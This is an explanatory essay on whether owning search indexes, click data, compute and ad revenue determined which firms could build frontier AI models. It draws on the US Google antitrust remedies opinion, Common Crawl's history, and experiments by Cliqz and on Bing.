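# How control of search and data platforms shaped which firms could pursue frontier AI

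## The question and a short chronology

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at a given date. Few companies build such models, and some of them had grown large in other businesses long before. The clearest example is Google, which has run the dominant general search engine (one that answers queries on any subject from the whole web) since the 2000s. Its share of the US market rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

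Search on that scale gave Google four things an AI developer might want. Its search index is the database of crawled web pages from which the engine picks its results. Its click-and-query data cover what users searched for, what results they saw and what they did next. It also has a worldwide network of datacenters and very large profits from the advertisements beside the results. Other big platforms have some of the same things. Microsoft has the Bing search engine and a cloud business, and Meta has the posts and advertising income of Facebook and Instagram.

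Economists have linked control of search and data platforms to success in frontier AI, without claiming that it determined which firms succeeded. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the big technology companies had the advantage in proprietary data, and noted that every developer of the most advanced models had links to one of them. They expected the top of the market to tend strongly towards natural monopoly. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) described fierce competition among the leading developers, but still saw economies of scale that might concentrate the market in time.

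Courts and regulators have acted on a related worry. The American judge wrote that the remedies hearing was partly about keeping Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives much the same reason for a 2026 decision that obliges Google to share search data. The judge and the Commission were thinking mainly of chatbots and search products, a narrower concern than who can train a frontier model, since several companies sell good chatbots built on somebody else's model.

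### How a frontier model is made

Building a model begins with a training corpus, the text, images, audio and video from which the model will learn. For language models, most of it comes from public web pages, and developers add data that they license from other companies. Duplicates and spam make a model worse, so a larger corpus is not always better, and developers discard much of what they collect. An expert witness at the Google remedies hearing described one corpus whose makers kept only 0.14 percent of the open-source data they started from.

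Pre-training comes next. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in its corpus. The model starts as an untrained neural network, now nearly always a transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training software presents a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one), and the software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the model can finish a sentence that begins "Once upon a time" or give the year Abraham Lincoln was born, because its parameters reflect the information in the corpus.

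Training and running AI models takes compute, or processing power. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips working together in a datacenter. By 2020, researchers had found that a model's performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it, and Vipra and Korinek called compute "a necessary condition to achieve scale". They cited an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost over $100 million. They added that many such estimates cover only the final training run, not the trial runs developers use to find a design that works.

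Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers train it further on narrower material, such as worked programming problems or questions with good answers, and often adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. This used to cost far less than pre-training, and some companies do only this part. Perplexity, which sells an AI search product, told the American court that it post-trains models pre-trained by Meta and DeepSeek. At the time of the 2025 hearing, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each pre-trained their own models.

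The list of four assets leaves out researchers, who choose the design, decide what goes into the corpus and judge which experiments deserve computing time. Google had many of them. Together with DeepMind, it contributed more papers to the leading AI conference in 2019 than any other organisation, by a count that Vipra and Korinek cite. Advertising money can hire such people, so their presence may be an indirect effect of owning a search engine. But researchers change employers, and until about 2023 they published most of what they found. The transformer is the main example, since Google paid for the work and all its rivals benefited.

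The four assets enter this process at different points. A search index could help at two of them, before and after training. Before training, a company that already crawls the web for its search engine has a ready source of text for the corpus, and Google uses its own crawl to pre-train its Gemini models. Rivals can use Common Crawl, a free public collection, or run their own crawlers. After training, a model has a knowledge cutoff because nothing in its parameters is newer than its corpus, and retraining takes weeks or months. Developers get around this by grounding, in which the system fetches fresh documents, often from a search index, when a question arrives, and the model uses them to answer. Grounding makes answers more accurate without changing the model's parameters, so an index could matter a good deal to a chatbot while adding little to the capability of the underlying model.

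User data is most obviously useful in post-training, where records of what people asked and how they reacted can show a developer what to improve. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor compared with the economies of scale in training. By contrast, *Echo* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents on users' corrections to their work, predicts that data from real use will become the main barrier to entry. The paper does not test this prediction, which also helps promote its method. Even if the prediction proves right, the data come from people using AI agents at work, and any lab with a popular product collects such data, whether or not it ever ran a search engine.

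AI companies need datacenters at every stage, from small early experiments to serving answers to customers. Advertising income can pay for all of these stages. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the fixed costs of AI favour firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. In the American remedies opinion, however, the court found that capital for AI companies was plentiful in 2025. OpenAI, which had no search advertising business, had just raised $40 billion.

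### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

"Determined" could mean three things here. An asset was necessary if no company could have reached the frontier without it, sufficient if owning it was enough to get a company there, and helpful if it made getting there cheaper or quicker but other causes decided the outcome.

The claim that an asset was necessary is the easiest of these to refute, since one clean counterexample is enough. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines, including a supercomputer on which Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion. This shows that a lab doesn't have to own its datacenters. It doesn't show that a lab can do without access to another company's, and Microsoft was an established platform with its own search engine. Ownership and access therefore need separate tests for each asset.

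The most telling cases are those in which a platform owner refused access. This happened at least once, when OpenAI sought a partnership with Google for grounding and Google declined. OpenAI remained among the leading developers and began building its own index. This case supports only limited conclusions, because OpenAI could still buy search results from other suppliers and because grounding affects the product more than the model.

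An asset was not sufficient if a company had it, tried to reach the frontier and fell short. Microsoft owned a search engine, datacenters and ample profits, and in 2025 it was still licensing models from OpenAI for Bing and its Copilot assistant. But it had also invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, so its reliance on those models does not show that it could not have built its own. Google is a better test because it held all four assets and had invented the transformer. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek judged its best model close to GPT-4 but not level with it. By 2025, according to the American court's findings, Google's models had no distinct advantage over their rivals on technical benchmarks. This record is strong evidence against the idea that the assets were enough to lead, but they may have been enough to catch up.

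Whether an asset was helpful is much harder to settle. That would require evidence on whether owners built frontier models sooner, whether they spent less on a model of the same quality, and what other labs had to give up in cash, equity or revenue to obtain a substitute. If owners were no earlier and spent no less, there would be little support for the claim that the asset helped. Developers now disclose less of this information. OpenAI did not publish even the size of GPT-4, and Google did not publish the size of its competing model. There are also very few companies to compare, and Google holds all the assets, so it is not possible to tell from its success which of them helped.

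Much depends on how strictly one defines the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, uses a sample that includes 164 frontier models released in 2025 alone, 79 of them from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Under that broad definition many developers qualify, and it is easy to find one that never owned a search index. A strict definition is closer to what people mean by the frontier, but it leaves only a handful of companies, too few to support a general rule.

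The answer may also depend on the date. Vipra and Korinek reported a 2022 estimate that AI developers could use up the internet's professionally edited text by 2024 and all its text by 2040. If public text runs short, private data that made little difference in 2020 could make a large difference later.

A last complication is that AI has its own feedback loop. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue buys more compute. Either venture capital or search advertising can start this loop. If the loop exists, it would explain why a few companies stay ahead, but it would not show that search put them there.

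### Chronology

- 2000s: Google becomes the dominant general search engine, with 80 percent of the US market by 2009.
- 2003–2004: Google engineers publish the Google File System and MapReduce, designs for storing and processing data on large clusters of ordinary computers.
- 2009: Three Google researchers argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.
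- 2012: A University of Toronto team wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, and the industry turns to deep learning.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, a London AI lab.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- August 2024: A US federal court rules that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising.
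- December 2024: The Chinese company DeepSeek launches a chatbot that gains tens of millions of users within weeks.
- September 2025: The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia orders Google to share some index and user-interaction data with approved rivals, and declines to make it sell its Chrome browser.
- July 2026: The European Commission specifies how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search, none of which may train general-purpose AI models on it.
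- October 2026: Google presses its appeal against the 2024 ruling, as MediaPost reported in *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).
- December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and Chinese developers make the best of those whose weights anyone can download.

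## Search indexes and web text

A search index and a training corpus both begin as web pages that a program has copied, but the index is used to find pages and the corpus is used to train models. The company with the largest index therefore doesn't necessarily have a head start in building models.

### How a search engine builds its index

Building a search index starts with a crawler, a program that fetches a web page, follows its links to other pages, and repeats the process. Many pages are copies, since the same article may appear at dozens of addresses, and the search engine has to recognise and drop them. At Google, this step cuts about 1 trillion links to the 100 billion that it processes for possible indexing, according to an exhibit cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google also scores the pages it crawls and tries to keep worthless ones, such as spam,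 out of the index.

The engine stores the remaining pages in a form it can search quickly. The classic form is an inverted index, which lists the pages containing each word, much like the index at the back of a book. Given the query "tram museum Lisbon", the engine compares three lists instead of scanning billions of pages. Search engines now do more than match words. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) describes RankEmbed, a Google neural network that can find the right documents even when the query lacks some of the relevant terms.

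A query may match millions of pages, so a search engine ranks them using signals, which are measurements of a page or of how well it fits the query. Some are simple counts, such as how often a word occurs or how many people clicked on the page. Google combines simple signals into more complex ones, and a few top-level signals go into the final score. PageRank, the signal that first set Google apart from its competitors, uses only the links between pages. It divides each page's score among the pages it links to, and a page's score is roughly the sum of the shares it receives. A link from a page with many incoming links therefore counts for more.

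The engine then has to keep the index fresh. A news site's front page changes by the minute, while a scanned newsletter may never change, so a crawler that visited both equally often would waste most of its visits. Google uses its quality and popularity scores, some of which draw on users' clicks, to decide how often to return to a page.

A training corpus takes much less work to build and maintain than a search index. Its makers also crawl the web, extract plain text, and remove duplicates and low-quality pages. But nobody looks up individual pages in the corpus, so it needs no ranking, and text that is some months old works almost as well as current text. Gaps also matter less. A search engine can't give a village pharmacy's opening hours if its index lacks the one page that lists them. Leaving that page out of a training corpus doesn't make the model worse at grammar or history, which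 countless other pages cover. The model probably wouldn't have learned the opening hours anyway, because language models are fairly accurate about information that recurs often in their training data but much less reliable on rarer facts.

### Common Crawl and the text for pre-training

A corpus still requires a crawl, and in the 2000s few people outside the search companies had a large one. In *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz said he had noticed in those years that researchers with new ideas about web data felt they had to take jobs at Google because they could test them nowhere else. His example was Google's translation software, which learned from online text in many languages and so depended on a massive crawl. If he was right, owning a crawl was nearly necessary for this kind of research at the time.

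Elbaz co-founded Applied Semantics, which Google bought in 2003 for $102 million (Card, *Financing Common Crawl*). In 2007 he founded the nonprofit Common Crawl to give web data to researchers who couldn't afford to crawl the web themselves. He or his family foundation has supplied most of its money since, so the sale to Google probably helped pay for the free alternative to Google's crawl. The original plan was for a search tool. Spivack, whom Elbaz approached with the idea, writes in *Announcing Common Crawl* that the aim was an open index anyone could build on, because Google and Microsoft were unlikely to hand their "crown jewels" to potential competitors.

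Common Crawl began collecting web pages in 2008 and had about 18 staff in 2026. About once a month it publishes a new crawl, typically of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download free from Amazon's servers. Its crawler gives priority to addresses that score well on PageRank and on harmonic centrality, which is higher for sites that can be reached from other sites through fewer links.

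An internal Google document disclosed at the remedies hearing described Common Crawl, with just over 3 billion documents in its latest release, as much smaller than Google's own repository. Card also warns against treating Common Crawl as a copy of the whole internet, since it holds only a small fraction of the pages a crawler could reach.

Common Crawl supplied enough web text for some of the most important models of their time. In 2019 even Google's researchers used it, filtering a single snapshot for quality to make C4, a dataset they used to train the T5 language models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models in the world, and filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80 percent of the tokens in its corpus. Meta used Common Crawl for the first LLaMA model in 2023. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, quoted by Common Crawl, looked at 47 large language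 models from 2019 to 2023 and found that developers had used filtered Common Crawl text to train at least 64 percent of them.

GPT-3 shows that a firm could pre-train a frontier model without owning a search engine. OpenAI had none, and most of the text came from a collection that any competitor could have downloaded. Microsoft supplied the computers, but this text did not depend on Microsoft's Bing. T5 is weaker evidence because Google's researchers, who had a far larger crawl in-house, may have chosen the public one in order to publish the dataset.

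These examples are old, and the leading developers disclose less about the training data for their current models. For Gemini, Google draws on Docjoins, its repository of pages that the search crawler has visited in the last few months, and calls the resulting dataset the Google Common Corpus. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta trained its later Llama models on data derived from open sources. If Google's larger crawl were a great help, Gemini would probably have stood out on the 2025 benchmarks, but it did not. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the crawl, because the labs also differ in chips, staff and methods. It does put a rough limit on how large the effect could be, unless Google was doing something else badly.

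### Grounding

A model that answers from its parameters alone lacks information from after its knowledge cutoff. It may also have learned rare facts poorly, or failed to retain facts that appeared in its training data, since parameters do not store text exactly. In all these cases the model may still produce a plausible but made-up answer, called a hallucination.

Grounding lets a model use information that is missing from its training data. When a user asks a question, the model turns it into one or more search queries, which the software sends to a search engine. The engine returns a short list of pages, and the software adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with links to the pages. The American judge's example was the singer Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. A model whose training data ended in October 2024 could not know of it, but a grounded model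 can find the news the same day.

Chatbots generally treat search results as fact, so the quality of the search limits the quality of the answer. Michael Schechter, who runs growth for Bing, testified that Microsoft's Copilot assistant is "only as good as the data that Bing has", according to a U.S. Department of Justice hearing exhibit. He gave the example of someone asking about nearby pizza restaurants. If Bing receives few local queries, Copilot may not even phrase its search well.

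Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch rather than its full search engine. FastSearch draws on RankEmbed and returns a shorter ranked list. It is quicker because it retrieves fewer documents, and its results are worse than those on Google's ordinary results page. Google evidently thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile for a chatbot, which suggests that the finest ranking matters less in grounding than in ordinary search. But the page with the answer must still be in the index, so the size of the index matters a lot.

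### The 80–20 problem

Witnesses at the remedies hearing described an "80–20 problem". In the short to medium term, a company with enough money can build an index that answers 80 percent of queries. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that one can reach that level "pretty quickly". The remaining 20 percent are rare, specific (long-tail) queries, and each may depend on an obscure page that the crawler has never visited. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, said his company may not know that some uncommon sources exist.

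In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked Google and Microsoft how they defined the tail of search queries. According to the CMA's *Appendix I*, both said they had no precise formal definition. Google counted the rarest queries that added up to 25 percent of its traffic, and Microsoft counted the last 30 percent.

Chatbots may have a longer tail of rare queries than search engines. People type "weather" or the name of their bank into a search engine and bring longer, odder questions to a chatbot. Turley estimated that a little more than half of what people want from ChatGPT involves long-tail queries. This is consistent with the 80–20 split, since an index can answer some rare queries, but it implies that the hard part of the problem is larger for OpenAI than the label "80–20" suggests.

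OpenAI's attempt to build its own search index shows how slow the work is. The company started the index because it had trouble with the quality of results from outside search providers, and it aimed to answer 80 percent of queries with its own technology. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025) reports Turley's testimony in April 2025 that this goal was still years away. Turley had a reason to stress the difficulty, since OpenAI stood to receive Google's data if the government won. Still, OpenAI's index was well behind Google's even though OpenAI was by then one of the richest startups in the world and had a model as good as Google's.

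Eddy Cue, a senior executive at Apple, also distinguished between models and indexes. The judge asked him what a competitor would need to challenge Google as the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Cue answered that the AI companies already had language models "as good or better than most" and that only their search indexes held them back. Apple had an interest in the case, since Google pays it a share of revenue for that default. But Apple had also studied the AI products closely before choosing ChatGPT for its devices, so Cue was in a position to judge them.

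Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* argues that competitors can replicate an index, and cites ChatGPT as proof because OpenAI built it without access to Google's. OpenAI did build an excellent chatbot this way, but ChatGPT is weak evidence that competitors can replicate an index, because it relied on other companies' search results for fresh facts.

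### Independent indexes and borrowed results

Google and Microsoft gave the CMA different evidence on how much worse the second-best index, Microsoft's Bing, is than Google's. In 2019 Google asked 200 UK consumers to compare the two engines' results for random queries. They judged the results about the same for 77 percent of queries, and preferred Google for 21 percent and Bing for 1.5 percent. In Microsoft's own test, 37 percent of people preferred Google and 35 percent preferred Bing when the brands were hidden. When the brands were visible, Google's lead widened to 42 percent against 23.

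Each company had a stake in the result of its own test, and neither test separated common queries from rare ones. In both, people saw little difference on a large share of queries. Microsoft also told the regulator that Google's perceived advantage was greatest for uncommon queries, which fits the 80–20 account. A lab with access to Bing's index would therefore have had adequate results for most questions and worse results mainly for uncommon ones.

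ChatGPT used Microsoft's search technology. In July 2024 OpenAI asked Google to be a second supplier, but Google declined a month later, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors. Google did supply Meta with search results for grounding. It also sells grounding on its results through Vertex AI, a cloud service, but customers receive only information from the pages, not the ranked list of results. Through the same service, Google's own Gemini app also gets parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

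Companies that rent search from a competitor have long complained that they get an inferior product. Ecosia, a small search engine that showed Bing's results, told the CMA that the results it received from Microsoft were not as good as those Bing showed its own users. Suppliers can also withdraw a service. Microsoft retired its older Bing search interfaces on 11 August 2025 and steered developers towards new grounding products, according to the market-research firm Sacra. Sacra also lists alternatives that do not depend on Google or Microsoft, including Brave, a browser company that sells access to its own web index for $5 per thousand requests.

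Companies can also get Google's results by scraping them. SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, runs searches on Google, copies the results pages and sells the data. Julien Khaleghy founded it in 2017, and its early customers were mostly marketers who wanted to know how their companies ranked. The Information, a technology news site, reported that AI startups had come to provide around 40 percent of SerpApi's business, and that its customers included Perplexity, Meta and the coding company Cursor. Some wanted text for training and others wanted live searches for their chatbots.

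OpenAI was also a SerpApi customer, according to The Information, although Khaleghy would not comment. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) that ChatGPT had been using scraped Google results for some answers about current events such as news and sports. SerpApi's website had named OpenAI as a customer as recently as May 2024, two months before OpenAI asked Google for a partnership.

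OpenAI seems to have been getting some of Google's results all along, with or without Google's permission. It is hard to say whether it could have made as good a product without Google's index in any form. But the results it got were good enough for ChatGPT to handle more than eight times as many daily queries as the Gemini app in March 2025, by Google's estimate.

### Websites that admit Google's crawler and block others

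An independent index also depends on websites allowing its crawler in. A site states its policy in robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl's crawler obeys the file. Publishers' incentives favour Google, because blocking its crawler would lose them visitors from Google Search, whereas they would notice no loss from blocking an unknown newcomer.

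The plaintiffs in the American case argued that Google should have to share the Knowledge Graph, partly because its scale leads publishers to admit its crawler and block those of its rivals. Mehta refused to order this because the Knowledge Graph does not come directly from user data and so was too far from the illegal conduct. The plaintiffs' point about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many sites behave this way. In the UK regulator's investigation of Google, the CMA (2025) heard a broader complaint, with widespread concerns from respondents that Google's index of billions of websites is "extremely hard for others to replicate". The CMA had not yet made its final decision when it reported these concerns.

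Blocking crawlers seems to do little harm to pre-training. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper that measured how much general knowledge a model loses when its developer respects websites' robots.txt opt-outs. The loss was close to zero. This finding suits Common Crawl, whose own crawler honours opt-outs, but it is also what one would expect if most general knowledge appears on many sites. Specialised subjects could be different, because a few publishers may hold most of the good text.

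Grounding is more exposed to crawler blocking. When the only page with the answer is on a site that blocks the crawler, other text cannot replace it. This will happen most often with rare queries, where newcomers are already weakest. Google's duty under the American judgment to share index data will not fully solve this, because rivals receive the addresses of pages but not their contents, and must still crawl the pages themselves. OpenAI has avoided part of the problem through content agreements with publishers, an option that suits a well-funded lab better than a small search engine.

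## Clicks, queries and the feedback loop

A company that builds a good index still lacks the records of what Google's users searched for and what they clicked on. The usual argument is that these records matter because they create a feedback loop. A search engine with more users collects more data, the data improve its results, and the better results bring in more users. By this argument, the advantage also passes to the company's models when it turns to AI. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

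### The theory

People who make this argument often start with *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 essay in which Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that large amounts of data beat elaborate models. Their main examples were speech recognition and machine translation, where computers learned from transcripts and translations that people had already made for other reasons. This is an argument for collecting a lot of text, which a company can do without having any users. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) cites the essay for the narrower possibility that Google's results are better because it has more data on past searches.

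Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller turned the loop into a formal model in 2021. As Klein and colleagues, who include Prüfer, summarise it, a market is data-driven if a firm's marginal cost of innovation (what it pays to make the product slightly better) falls as the firm gathers more information about its users. The firm with fewer users then pays more for every improvement, even if its technology is better.

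Suppose an improvement costs the leader $4 million and a challenger $8 million, and would earn the challenger $10 million if the leader didn't respond. The leader can match it for half the price, and if it does, the challenger probably loses money. Investors who expect this won't fund the challenger. The leader knows this, so it has little reason to improve its own product. The market ends up with one dominant firm and little innovation.

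Yahoo is an awkward case for the model because it led search in the 1990s and Google overtook it. Klein and colleagues answer that the market was not yet data-driven, since Yahoo sorted websites by hand and Google's PageRank used only the links between pages. Google began to learn from clicks in 2001 and led the market by 2003. This reading is reasonable, but it implies that a newcomer can overtake a leader with an idea that doesn't depend on clicks.

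Language models may be such an idea. As evidence against this, Klein and colleagues note that Google's share of search stayed at about 90 percent after Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023. But that evidence concerns a chatbot inside a search engine few people used. ChatGPT was handling about 1.2 billion queries a day by March 2025, by Google's estimate.

### More users, more data

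Google clearly leads its rivals in search data. Mehta found that people enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. He also cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

Besides the queries, the records show which link a user clicked, how long the pointer hovered over a link, and whether the user came straight back from a page, which suggests the page didn't help. One of Google's systems, Navboost, is essentially a very large table of the results people clicked for each query. Google feeds it 13 months of data, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

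Google won some of these users by paying to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers, rather than through better results. Its default contracts covered about half of all American queries, and the judge found that they had contributed directly to its lead in data. Part of the apparent feedback loop was therefore the effect of paid distribution.

### How much more data improve the results

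Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that promised its users privacy, had its own index and collected click data through its Human Web software. The software came with the Cliqz browser and with 1 percent of Firefox downloads in Germany, and it anonymously recorded the searches people made on any engine, including Google. A company can therefore collect click data without a popular search engine if it has software in enough browsers.

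In April 2020 Cliqz ran an experiment for Klein and colleagues. They ranked one week's queries by popularity, divided them into five groups and drew 1,000 queries from each. Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 queries at 12 levels of click data, from 100 percent down to 0.1 percent. It kept its index and algorithm fixed, so any difference in the results came from the amount of click data.

Two research assistants and 563 paid online workers then rated the top five results on a scale from 1 to 7, for 493 of the queries and five of the 12 data levels. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced them.

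For the three more popular groups of queries, quality rose until Cliqz had about 20 percent of its data and then levelled off, but for the two rarest groups it was still rising at 100 percent. According to the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, moving from half the data to all of it raised the average rating of the rarest queries by 0.31 points and left the rating of the most popular ones unchanged. With only 1 percent of its data, Cliqz found no results for half of the queries.

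The ratings of the three engines, each using all its data, show a similar pattern:

| Query group | Average searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

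Bing had far less data than Google, yet the raters put it only 0.24 points behind on the rarest queries. Cliqz was a full point behind. The engines also differ in their indexes and algorithms, so data may not explain the whole gap.

The two rarest groups made up 74 percent of traffic, and Klein and colleagues conclude that search engines compete mainly on rare queries. But what counts as rare depends on the size of the sample. A query that Cliqz's users typed once in a week may be fairly common on Bing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that queries with fewer than 100 searches made up about 39 percent of a year's searches on Bing.

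Rounding in the Cliqz experiment probably exaggerates the effect on rare queries. To simulate a smaller engine, Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down. At the 50 percent level, a page with ten clicks for a given query kept five, but a page with one click kept none. A real engine with half the users would have recorded about half of those single clicks. Cliqz considers its method conservative for other reasons, because a real engine with less data would have noisier click counts and its algorithm would have learned from less. It is hard to say which error is larger.

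Klein and colleagues say data sharing is necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that more data on rare queries would help a very small search engine. It could not show whether Cliqz would ever have caught up with Google, because Cliqz had only its own data to test. Two days after the experiment, the company announced that it was closing.

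A better algorithm can replace some of the data. Google trains RankEmbed, its neural network for matching queries with pages, on a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ranking models, and RankEmbed produces better results. But the training data still comes from Google's search logs and from human raters' scores. The judge found that RankEmbed contributed to Google's lead in quality, and a Google executive testified that it was particularly helpful for long-tail queries.

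### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues estimated the value of more data for Bing, which is already large, unlike the tiny Cliqz. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing during the previous year and followed them for a year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to the results. People who search for a news story on the first day may be keener to read about it than people who search for it a month later. The researchers therefore used only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result.

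The relation they found is close to logarithmic. If *n* is the number of past searches for a query, the click-through rate is roughly

rate = starting rate + 0.0056 × ln(*n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, doubling the number of searches always adds the same amount, 0.0056 × ln(2), or about 0.4 percentage points. Going from 10 searches to 100 adds 1.3 points. Adding the next 1.3 points takes another 900 searches, and the 1.3 after that takes another 9,000.

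Google has eight or nine times as many searches as Bing, so the two companies' combined data would be nine or ten times what Bing has now. By the formula, that would raise Bing's average click-through rate by 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points, from 23.5 percent to about 24.8 percent, which is the reported figure. Users would click the top result in about 13 more searches per thousand.

The fitted curve flattens a little more slowly than a pure logarithm. Between 300 and 1,900 searches it rises by 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 under the simple formula. An earlier study of search logs by He and colleagues found a rise of about 2 points over the same range. With the published coefficients, the full curve puts Bing at about 25.5 percent if it had Google's data, so 24.8 percent looks like a low estimate, though the gain is modest either way.

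Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the curve from new queries alone and had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also had to assume that extra data affect clicks only by changing the results and their order. They measured only the benefit of click data, not the other advantages of size, such as being able to afford a larger index.

### Whether better results win users

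The same researchers ran a field experiment on why people use Google. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a paid survey site, and 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The researchers excluded people who searched too little, gave answers that didn't match their records, or left early, and analyzed the remaining 1,461. Ninety-six percent of participants had been using Google for most of their searches.

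The authors assigned Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | What the authors did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | No change in search engine |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default engine and helped them set it | 1.2 percent switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 81 percent accepted, and Bing still had 46 percent of these after two months |
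| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | At $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of the switchers stayed |

The active-choice result suggests that most people use Google because they prefer it, or at least think they do. The switch-bonus result suggests that some of them are wrong about Bing. In a follow-up survey of people who had chosen to stay with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it, so habit mattered as well as quality. The people who took the money were also those who minded switching least, and the third who stayed were only about 19 percent of everyone offered the $10.

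Defaults worked partly because people neglected to change them. Of the people who took $10 to switch to Bing for two days and then never switched back, 42 percent said they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. The authors estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their search engine. But they think the main effect of Google's default position in Chrome is that people never try Bing and so never find out how good it is.

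The experiment also tested whether search quality affects which engine people use. For half of the people in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page, without telling them. They rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Reversing the results changes quality much more than access to Google's click data would, so the effect of quality on users' choices is the weakest part of the feedback loop for search.

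Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to simulate several policies for the American desktop market, where Bing has about 11 percent:

- If users knew how good both engines were, paid attention and could switch at no cost, Bing's share would rise to 24 percent.
- A screen in Chrome asking people to choose an engine would add 1.3 points.
- Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would cost consumers the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.
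- Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points at almost no cost to consumers.
- Giving Bing all of Google's click data would leave Google's share the same after rounding.

The last result comes from multiplying two uncertain numbers, the effect of data on quality and the effect of quality on users. When the simulation used the strongest response to quality that the study's data allow, data sharing still mattered much less than removing the obstacles to switching. The study did not cover phones, where changing the default may be harder, and its participants were richer, better educated and more often white than American adults in general. It also did not simulate an engine the size of Cliqz, for which the data would be worth more.

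Several of the authors have ties to Microsoft or Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The conclusion about data sharing suits Google, and the conclusion that people underrate Bing suits Microsoft.

### From search data to AI models

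Click data may do little for a language model, even if they help a search engine. Google considered pre-training its base Gemini models on them but decided that the benefit did not justify it. The judge noted that Google's competitors evidently don't pre-train on click data either, citing a summary by Google's lawyers of testimony from Microsoft and OpenAI. One likely reason is that a click record contains very little language. It links a short query to a web address, and the text of the page is often in the training corpus already.

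Google uses some search data in post-training. Its Search team adapts Gemini to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, using a model called MAGIT that it trains on "Search data". The plaintiffs never explained what kind of data these were, how much Google used or what difference they made. Their expert, Durrett, testified that a better index should logically lead to better grounded answers, but he offered no opinion on whether Google's AI products were better than its competitors'. The judge saw no evidence that more click data had made them better, and refused to order Google to share its Gemini training data.

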